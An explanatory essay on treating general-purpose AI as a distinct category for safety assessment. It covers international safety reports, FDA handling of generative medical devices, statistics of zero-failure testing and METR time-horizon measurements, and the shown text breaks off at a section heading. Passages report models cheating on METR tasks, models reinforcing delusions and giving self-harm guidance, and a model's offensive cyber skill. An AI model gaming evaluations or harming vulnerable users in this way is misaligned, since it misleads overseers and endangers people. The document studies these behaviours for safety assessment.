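# General-Purpose AI as a Category for Safety Assessment and Regulation

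## What is general-purpose AI, and why do safety reports single it out?

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One model can draft a letter, translate it, look for a fault in a computer program and explain the results of a blood test. Most AI before about 2020 did a single job, such as filtering spam or scoring loan applicants. People could start assessing the safety of such a program by asking what would happen if it did that job badly.

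General-purpose AI is not designed for any single task. Since 2023, governments and international bodies have treated it as a separate subject, with dedicated scientific reports and, in a growing number of places, specific legal duties. They argue that people use it for almost anything, that it changes quickly, and that even its makers understand it poorly. It is disputed whether these reasons justify a separate category, and the debate is hard to follow without knowing a few terms.

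### Models, systems and neighbouring terms

An AI model is the trained mathematical core of an application. An AI system is the product people use, which combines one or more models with other software. In the usual example, from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app that runs on it is a system. By early 2026, ChatGPT combined several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

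The line between a model and a system is less clear than the illustration suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They counted 83 definitions of a system or a related term and 43 of a model, and many of the model definitions defined a model only in relation to a system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations that use those numbers). A system would be the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs.

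Courts and regulators already have to draw this line. In a Chinese case over the app AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of the app had drawn the material out. Italy's data protection authority faced a harder case in 2023. It objected to how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train the model behind ChatGPT, but it banned the ChatGPT service and let it return once OpenAI had given users more information. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may by then have been embedded in the model itself, which that remedy did not address.

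The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines an AI model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or can be adapted to do so. The model still counts as general-purpose if it has been adapted mainly to a narrower set of tasks. An AI system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model. Adapting a model can mean fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), wording its instructions carefully, or building it into a larger system.

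Whether a system counts as general-purpose AI therefore depends on the model it is built on, not on how it is used. A customer-service bot that only answers questions about parcels counts if it is built on a general-purpose model, so the category includes many products with one narrow job. The number of media a model handles doesn't matter either. A model that only reads and writes text qualifies, and image generators, video generators, robot controllers and even some models that work only within structural biology can too.

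Narrow AI is the opposite: AI specialised for one task or a few very similar ones, such as a program that flags suspicious card payments. "Foundation model" is an older name that covers much the same ground as "general-purpose AI model", but it stresses the model's position underneath other products more than its range of abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes foundation models as large, broadly trained systems that underpin a wide range of applications. (It calls them systems, which gives an idea of how loosely people use the two words.)

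A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. In May 2024, the international experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, focused on AI at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Eight months later, their examples included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. By the end of 2026, all of these models were far behind the frontier. Models that fall behind are still general-purpose, but they are not the main subject of the scientific reports.

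Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI is a much weaker notion. It requires that a model can do a variety of tasks but sets no standard for how well, and models met it while they were still making elementary mistakes. Assessing or regulating general-purpose AI therefore doesn't require a view on how near AGI is.

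### How developers make a general-purpose model

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, images or sound. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and the network gradually learns patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Next they build the model into a product, with an interface,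 perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests and replies, and software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser. After release, they monitor the product's performance and update it. Bengio and colleagues, whose account this follows, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Two features of this process matter for safety. First, the model acquires its broad abilities in pre-training, often before anyone has decided what products it will be used in. Second, different firms may carry out different stages. For example, one company may train a model that another turns into a customer-service bot. The developer may then know little about how the model is used, and the company deploying it may know little about the model itself.

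Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. A FLOP count in this sense is an amount. FLOP per second, which looks nearly the same on the page, is the speed of a chip. Multiplication connects them:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training

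Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The compute used to train the most advanced models was growing about fourfold a year at the time of Bengio's 2024 and 2025 reports.

Several laws use training compute to identify the most capable models. It is a useful but rough guide to ability, and it has become less reliable. Developers now get much of their improvement by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, which does not count toward training compute. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have transferred much of a leading model's ability this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

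### What a safety assessment consists of

Assessing the safety of a model or system means working out what harm it could do, estimating how likely and how severe that harm is, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Risk management includes this assessment, along with measures to reduce the risk and monitoring to check whether those measures work.

In 2025, for example, several AI companies asked whether their new models could help a novice develop a biological weapon. They tested the models before release and could not rule it out, so they released them with additional safeguards. The testing step did not produce a probability, which is typical. Bengio concedes in the 2025 report that in many cases the best methods for general-purpose AI do not provide the quantitative risk estimates that engineers have in other safety-critical fields.

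Assessors draw on several kinds of evidence. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that yield a score. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Outside auditors can examine a model and the data and methods used to build it, as far as the company lets them. Threat modelling means trying to work out in advance who might misuse the model and how, and incident reports record what went wrong after release. Good assessments combine these, which takes expertise, time, and usually more access than companies like to give.

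The international reports sort the harms themselves under three heads. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Malfunctions run from false medical advice to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, in these reports, are the effects of widespread deployment, such as lost jobs. (EU law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.)

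The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI holds that evaluations should cover the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. That seems right for a finished product, but a developer who releases a model for others to build on cannot follow this advice in full, because most of the products that will use the model do not exist yet.

### How the reports after Bletchley chose their subject

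In November 2023, representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI Safety Summit. The summit's declaration identified "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI and also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The countries present agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which Bengio chaired. The mandate leaned towards the most capable models from the start, but the experts still had to decide whether "advanced AI" should mean general-purpose AI.

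Their interim report came out in May 2024, about six months after it was commissioned. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The report covered only general-purpose AI. Bengio explained that this kind of AI had advanced fastest, that its risks were less studied and less well understood, and that the writers had little time. On the same page, the writers acknowledged that this scope left out narrow AI, which is used in medicine, advertising and banking, and can lead to biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations. Narrow AI also has military uses, including autonomous weapons, which the writers left to other forums. They still drew on evidence about narrow AI where it helped.

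The interim report's focus on general-purpose AI seems to reflect a decision about where a group of experts with half a year could contribute the most, and that decision is easy to defend. The focus does not imply that general-purpose AI is more dangerous than narrow AI. Ranking the two by harm would have required comparing them, which the report does not attempt.

The first full report, published in January 2025 with 96 contributors, had the same scope but no longer cited a shortage of time. It still cited general-purpose AI's rapid progress and the lack of research on it, and Bengio added that technology companies had deployed it widely to consumers and businesses. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The admission about narrow AI stayed almost word for word, next to a remark that the scope of any future reports was still undecided. The report therefore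 kept a scope first chosen partly for lack of time, without any new argument that narrow AI mattered less.

Two shorter updates followed in late 2025. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described the October update as a bridge to the next full edition. The November update covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

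The second full edition, in February 2026, is narrower. Bengio and colleagues kept general-purpose AI as the subject but confined themselves to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. A footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the matters that the 2025 edition had covered and the new one did not. They gave two reasons. Careful analysis is worth most where uncertainty is greatest, because there governments must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long for strong evidence. And other bodies, the UN panel among them, were looking at the broader effects. The chapters of the three editions show how the subject changed:

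| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose AI | General-purpose AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Reasons | Fastest progress; less-studied risks; little time | Fastest progress; less-studied risks; wide deployment | Greatest uncertainty at the frontier; other bodies cover broader effects |
| Malicious use | Fake content, disinformation, cyber offence, dual-use science | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks | Generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
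| Malfunctions | Product faults, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

Market concentration and the divide between countries lost their separate sections as well, and risks to human autonomy gained one.

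"Emerging" is a slightly misleading word for the risks that remained. The 2026 edition still covers scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, which it describes as well documented, but it dropped bias, which was also well documented. Risks were chosen for their closeness to the frontier, and neither the novelty of a harm nor the number of people it hurts decided the choice. That test is not easy to apply, since nobody needs the newest model to write a convincing scam.

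The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, has a mandate covering all non-military AI, so it could have treated general-purpose and narrow AI side by side. Instead, its first report, published in July 2026, makes foundation models and general-purpose AI its "main topic" and notes that these are the systems now being deployed at scale. The report also covers much of what the safety report had set aside, including bias, privacy, environmental effects and children's rights. It discusses task-specific AI briefly, crediting it with measurable benefits where the task is well defined, the data are available and institutions can deploy it deliberately.

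The two series have therefore divided the work by type of risk. One covers frontier risks and the other covers broader effects, but both look mainly at the same technology, and neither takes narrow AI as its main topic. Harms such as the biased hiring tools and car crashes in the 2024 report are still largely left to other bodies. This may change, as the panel plans briefs on particular themes. Its next annual report will inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

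### Breadth, speed and uncertainty

The usual case for treating general-purpose AI separately is that it is broad, fast-moving and poorly understood. These are three separate arguments, though people tend to present them as one, and the reports use them differently. Speed and poor understanding are among the reasons Bengio gave in 2024 and 2025 for the choice of subject. Breadth is not among those reasons, but it appears in the definition and again in the explanation of why risk management is difficult. The same system may give medical advice, search computer code for vulnerabilities and generate photographs, so an assessor can hardly anticipate every use, let alone test for it.

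Wide deployment, which Bengio added as a reason in 2025, probably doesn't belong on the list. It raises the stakes, which is a reason to assess general-purpose AI well, but it doesn't make this kind of AI harder to assess than any other. By the UN panel's figures, more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week by mid-2026. But spam filters and the algorithms that rank social media posts also reach enormous numbers of people, and nobody concludes that they need a category of their own.

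Breadth, speed and scientific uncertainty can each occur without the others. Electricity has extremely broad uses, yet physicists understand it very well. A narrow neural network that reads X-rays may be as opaque as a chatbot, so uncertainty about inner workings cannot by itself distinguish general-purpose AI from other AI.

The three arguments, from breadth, speed and uncertainty, would also stop applying under different conditions. The argument from breadth will hold as long as developers go on building models in this way. If progress stalled for five years, assessors could catch up and the argument from speed would no longer apply, but the other two would. Nothing in 2026 suggests a stall. The argument from uncertainty rests on two kinds of ignorance. Developers do not know in any detail how their models produce a given output, because they train the models rather than program them, and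 working this out is a hard scientific problem. In 2024 researchers had also not studied many of the risks for long, a gap that time and money can close.

So each argument needs its own test. The argument from breadth depends on whether a model without a fixed purpose needs a different kind of assessment from a product with one, or only more work. The argument from speed depends on whether results go out of date before anyone can act on them. The argument from uncertainty depends on whether external tests can make up for not knowing how a model works inside, as they sometimes can. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. The arguments also support different remedies. If only the argument from breadth held up, assessors would need new methods. If only speed did, they would need to assess models more often, and if only uncertainty did,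 they would need to trust every result less, including reassuring ones.

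## Why is a model without a fixed purpose hard to assess for safety?

Most product safety law starts from a product's intended purpose, which the maker states. Assessors list the ways people are likely to use and misuse the product, estimate the harm in each case, and test the product under those conditions. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the product goes on sale for that purpose, but a new purpose calls for a new assessment.

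Every later step in a safety assessment depends on first knowing what the product is for. A tester uses a ladder's purpose, for example, to decide how much weight to put on it and at what angle to lean it. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot specify this purpose, because customers and users decide it.

### Intended use in medical devices

Medical devices are a useful comparison because their rules are strict and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been working since 2024 on how to apply them to generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). US law treats software as a medical device only if someone intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, defines intended use as the general purpose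 of a product or its function. This depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, which may be shown by what they say, how the product is designed or how they distribute it.

A medical device's intended use determines whether the FDA has jurisdiction over it and helps determine which of three risk classes it falls into. Many makers of low- and moderate-risk devices have to show that their device is equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA compares the intended uses of the two. The intended use also determines what to measure. For a diagnostic device, the measurements include sensitivity (the share of sick people it correctly identifies as sick) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy).

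This works for AI with a fixed purpose. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Generative products can also make progress with the FDA if their task is narrow enough. In 2026 the FDA gave "Breakthrough" status to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This status eases development and review but is not clearance to sell.

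### Where the steps fail

The FDA notes that developers of foundation models generally don't intend them for any particular medical use. The model underneath a medical product therefore has no intended medical use to assess, and a device maker's duties begin with the product.

Even a product with a declared purpose can act outside it if it runs on a generative model. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up whether the medical literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug. As conventional software, the app carries so little risk that the FDA generally doesn't enforce the device rules against it. If the same app runs on a generative model without enough controls, it may go beyond the lookup its maker intended and recommend a different combination, which amounts to treatment advice, or it may make up an interaction.

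Users change a model's purpose too. Many adults and teenagers turn to chatbots for psychological support, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025. The meeting was about generative AI devices for mental health, and the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That exclusion was natural in a system built on intended use, but it meant that the committee discussed a hypothetical device instead of the chatbots people were already using for the same purpose.

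Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how much this matters. Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher, argued that the FDA's distinction between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, since vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, replied in effect that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk products. Hull's argument is reasonable for an app whose maker limits it to stress and relationships, but much weaker for a general chatbot, because no one has limited what people discuss with it.

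The next step is to list the uses, which is manageable when software accepts only certain inputs. A program that asks for an age, a blood pressure and a cholesterol level can receive only a limited number of combinations. A chatbot takes free text, and the FDA points out that a patient's laboratory results, vital signs and history may form a combination that never came up in development. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know whether it will be used for medicine at all.

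Without a list of a model's uses, assessors cannot put a single figure on the harm it could do. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes to place each function of a medical device that uses generative AI on a grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A function with a set job has one place on this grid, but a general-purpose model could be almost anywhere on it, since the same model might explain to a student what a blood test measures and, in another company's product, order the test.

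The FDA wrote in 2024 that it is unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input to a generative device. The 2026 paper adds that the range of inputs may be too large even for the usual method, extensive testing on a representative sample, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The main obstacle is probably deciding what the sample should represent, rather than the number of possible inputs. Polls and drug trials get useful results from samples because someone has defined the population. A device's intended purpose defines that population, for example adults with suspected pneumonia. For a general-purpose model, more tests do not solve the problem, because nobody can say which requests a sample should represent, and the answer changes whenever a customer builds something new.

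Approval, the last step, assumes that someone controls how far a product's purpose extends. The November 2025 committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder. The FDA then asked about widening its use in stages: sale without a prescription, diagnosis without a clinician, treatment of several conditions at once, and use by patients under 22. The advisers wanted more evidence as the risks rose. They suggested trials to show that an autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement, and separate development for each age group, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). A device maker has to justify each of these extensions, whereas people can use a general chatbot in all of these ways as soon as it is released.

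The committee's remedy was to have makers define the purpose. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records that it asked them to describe the intended use, specific use cases, the care setting, the role of any human supervisor and the expertise that users need. In 2025 the committee added that a product's function should not shift away from its intended use, and it suggested automated reminders to users of what the product is for. This is good advice for a finished device, but it leaves the developer of the underlying model with little to do except supply information, and the committee acknowledged in 2024 that device makers might not get much information from developers.

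### One model in three products

Suppose three companies license the same model. One builds a tutoring app for schoolchildren, another builds a tool that listens to hospital consultations and writes the notes, and the third builds a coding agent that edits a company's software with little supervision. The model's parameters are identical in all three.

| Product | Typical hazards | Who suffers | Who is well placed to prevent it |
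|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring app | A confident but wrong explanation; a bad reply to a distressed child | Children, who may not notice the error | The app's maker, teachers and parents |
| Hospital note-taker | An invented diagnosis; a missing allergy | Patients, who may never see the note | The clinician who signs the note, and the hospital |
| Coding agent | A security hole; a deleted database | Customers of the company whose software it edits | The company that sets the agent's permissions and reviews its work |

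The same behaviour can be useful in one product and dangerous in another. A tutor needs a model that can invent things, such as a new arithmetic problem about trains, but in the note-taker invention is the main hazard. The FDA gives the example of a product that is meant to summarise a consultation but may produce a diagnosis the doctor never raised. Similarly, a model that declines to discuss security flaws may suit a classroom, but it makes a poor coding agent because finding such flaws is part of the job. No single setting of the model would be safe and useful in all three products.

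The knowledge needed to prevent harm is also split. The model's developer can reduce how often the model invents facts in general, but it cannot see that a particular note omits a penicillin allergy. The clinician can notice the omission but cannot find out why the model made it. The company that builds the model into a product may know little about the model, but it is still responsible. Under FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, a device maker that uses someone else's software gives up control over that software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety.

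The example supports the claim that assessing a model cannot replace assessing the product that uses it. Some critics go further and conclude from cases like these that safety is not a property of a model at all, but some hazards remain with a model across different products.

### A skill that nobody aimed for

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable frontier model yet, with large gains over its predecessor on many benchmarks. The model was also unusually good at breaking into software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

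A developer can hardly train a model to be excellent at programming and expect it to be useless at finding and exploiting security flaws, because these tasks use the same skills. Programmers find security flaws the way they find ordinary bugs, by reading code closely and noticing where it does something its writer didn't intend. An exploit, the program that takes advantage of a flaw, is also code, so writing one is a programming task.

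Outside testing by the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier frontier models. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers directed it to and gave it network access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

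Anthropic gave only members of a programme called Project Glasswing access to the model. The members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own code before similar models became widely available. The main concern, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was that the model could turn flaws into working components and combine them into a complete attack.

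An assessment based on the purpose of the training, which was to improve coding and reasoning, could easily have missed the model's cyber skill. Anthropic found it by testing for cyber ability directly, as the AI Security Institute had done with other models since 2023. The case counts against assessing by purpose. It also shows that testers can catch an unplanned skill if they know to look for it, though a skill they haven't thought to test for would be harder to catch.

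### What 10,000 clean tests can show

If a model passes every one of a large number of tests, an assessor can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula that statisticians call the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

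The formula takes only a few steps to derive. If each test has a probability p of failure and the tests are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 tests with no failures, p could be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

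A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot establish that.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The problem so far is one of scale, and spam filters share it. A hospital tool with the same test record and 200 uses a day could produce at most about one failure every 17 days, and a clinician might catch it. Breadth adds another problem because it leaves fewer tests for each use. If the assessor spreads the 10,000 tests evenly over 1,000 kinds of use, each kind gets ten. Ten clean tests are too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate. The assessor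 may therefore have good evidence about the average request but almost none about a particular kind, such as requests to check a drug dose.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, the condition under which Winkler, Smith and Fryback state the rule in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Tests of AI models often violate this assumption because test writers commonly produce many questions by varying a few templates. If 10,000 questions came from 100 templates, and the variants of each template passed or failed together, the assessor would effectively have 100 trials and an upper limit of 3%.

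The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The limit of 0.03% applies only to requests like those in the test, and results before release often fail to predict how a model performs afterwards. The assumption fails completely for malicious users, because they don't send typical requests but look for one that makes the model fail. Someone who tried 10,000 requests at random would have about a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.03%, and a skilled attacker does better than random.

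Failure is also harder to define for a model without a fixed purpose. A biopsy can settle whether an X-ray program missed a tumour, but deciding whether a chatbot gave a grieving person bad advice takes judgement. Assessors must also judge how serious the errors are, since 300 wrong doses a day are worse than 300 clumsy sentences. They have to make these judgements for every subject that people might raise.

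### Testing abilities instead of uses

Since assessors cannot list all the uses of a general-purpose model, they mostly test whether it has certain dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. There are far fewer such capabilities than uses, and a negative result covers many uses at once. If a model really cannot write a working exploit, a criminal cannot use it to write one through any product. The AI Security Institute takes this approach in its cyber tests, which have moved from questions in a chat window to hacking puzzles and then simulated attacks as models improved.

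The FDA is considering something similar for medicine. Its 2026 paper suggests a competency-based approach that borrows from how hospitals and licensing boards evaluate doctors. Medical schools don't test students on every case they might see in their careers. The equivalent of a board exam would test a generative device in five areas: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication, and performance across different populations, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Clinical confirmation would follow, which could range from a limited study of past cases to a trial alongside real care. One possible standard is the performance of a median clinician.

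Exams are informative about doctors partly because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. Examiners can assume that someone who passes will usually notice when a question makes no sense. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA's committee in 2025 that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but failed to recognise impossible questions and answered them with high confidence. Bengio and colleagues call such performance "jagged", and in early 2026 they cited models that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. An exam for a model therefore has to include things that nobody would think of asking a person. This makes the FDA's second stage, which takes place in realistic conditions, the more valuable one.

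Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, but a patient depends on what it typically does. A positive result shows that harm is possible, but how much harm follows depends on who has access, what they want and how good the defences are. Some of the worst outcomes require no special ability. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin presented evidence to the 2025 committee that language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. A model needs no expertise to agree with someone who is deluded, so tests for hacking or weapons skills would not reveal the problem, and a test of medical knowledge might not either.

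The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Real use would then supply the sample that testers cannot construct in advance. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen had already argued in 2025 that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. Monitoring also works only if someone notices the failures, which is easier in a hospital than in a private conversation at home. The proposal has no legal force for now, and the FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion only. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

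The proposal would not cover general-purpose models themselves. The FDA would evaluate the final product as users receive it, and the product would still need a declared medical purpose. A hospital can use exams of this kind to check whether a note-taker is fit for its wards, but they don't show the model's developer whether the model is fit for whatever else people build on it.

### When many products share one model

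A fault in a widely used model can reach every product that runs on it. When airbag inflators from the supplier Takata turned out to be liable to explode, many car makers had to recall vehicles at the same time. But an inflator does one job, so the fault looked much the same in every car. A fault in a general-purpose model may look different in each product. Suppose the model tends to miss the word "not" in long passages. A tutoring app then marks a correct answer wrong, a medical note-taker records an allergy that the patient denied having, and a coding agent reverses a security check. The three companies receive complaints that seem unrelated, and none has much reason to suspect the model.

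A second opinion also offers less protection when it comes from a tool built on the same model as the first. If three independent tools each miss 1% of cases, all three will miss the same case about once in a million. If they run on one model and the misses come from a fault in that model, all three could miss the same case as often as once in a hundred. Buyers may not know that their tools share a model. The FDA's 2024 briefing notes that a tool for spotting tumours in a biopsy image and a chatbot for discussing the pathology report could be built on the same foundation model. If a patient asked the chatbot to check the result, it might repeat the first tool's mistake.

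This is a strong reason to assess the model as well as the products, even though only the products have purposes. One examination could serve every company that builds on the model, and one repair could reach all their customers. The FDA's 2026 paper makes a modest start with voluntary "master files". The developer of a foundation model would give the FDA information about it once, and device makers could then, with permission, refer to that file in their own applications.

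However, a repair can also cause new problems. An update that makes the model a better programmer may also change how it summarises a consultation, and the hospital's supplier can test for that only if it knows the model has changed. Covington reports that the FDA has asked for ideas on how device makers could detect such updates, including contract terms and technical controls. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, device makers can keep the version they tested, but the developer cannot recall a faulty copy.

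## What does rapid progress do to a safety assessment?

When a hospital's supplier learns that the model behind its note-taker has changed, it can test the note-taker again. This works as long as the test finishes before the next change arrives. The difficulty caused by rapid progress therefore depends on how fast the models improve and how long assessors and lawmakers need to do their work.

### How fast the models improve

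Ordinary benchmarks are bad at measuring progress over several years. Models soon get nearly everything right, researchers write harder tests, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) rated tasks by how long they take a person with the right expertise. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person.

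The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to this:

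odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has 4-to-1 odds of succeeding at a four-hour task, or an 80% chance.

Those are close to the real figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Its horizon was about 16 hours, and its horizon at 80% success was about four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. (METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.)

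GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours less than three months later. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and calculated a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

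The estimates are weakest for the best models. METR's revised set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times are estimates. Models also cheat, and on review METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an expert who knew the project would probably have been faster. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they were also a small and biased sample.

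A doubling of an AI's time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

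These faults make any single figure unreliable, but they affect the trend less. The horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and a constant error, such as human times that are all double what they should be, would not change that growth.

In November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

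### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

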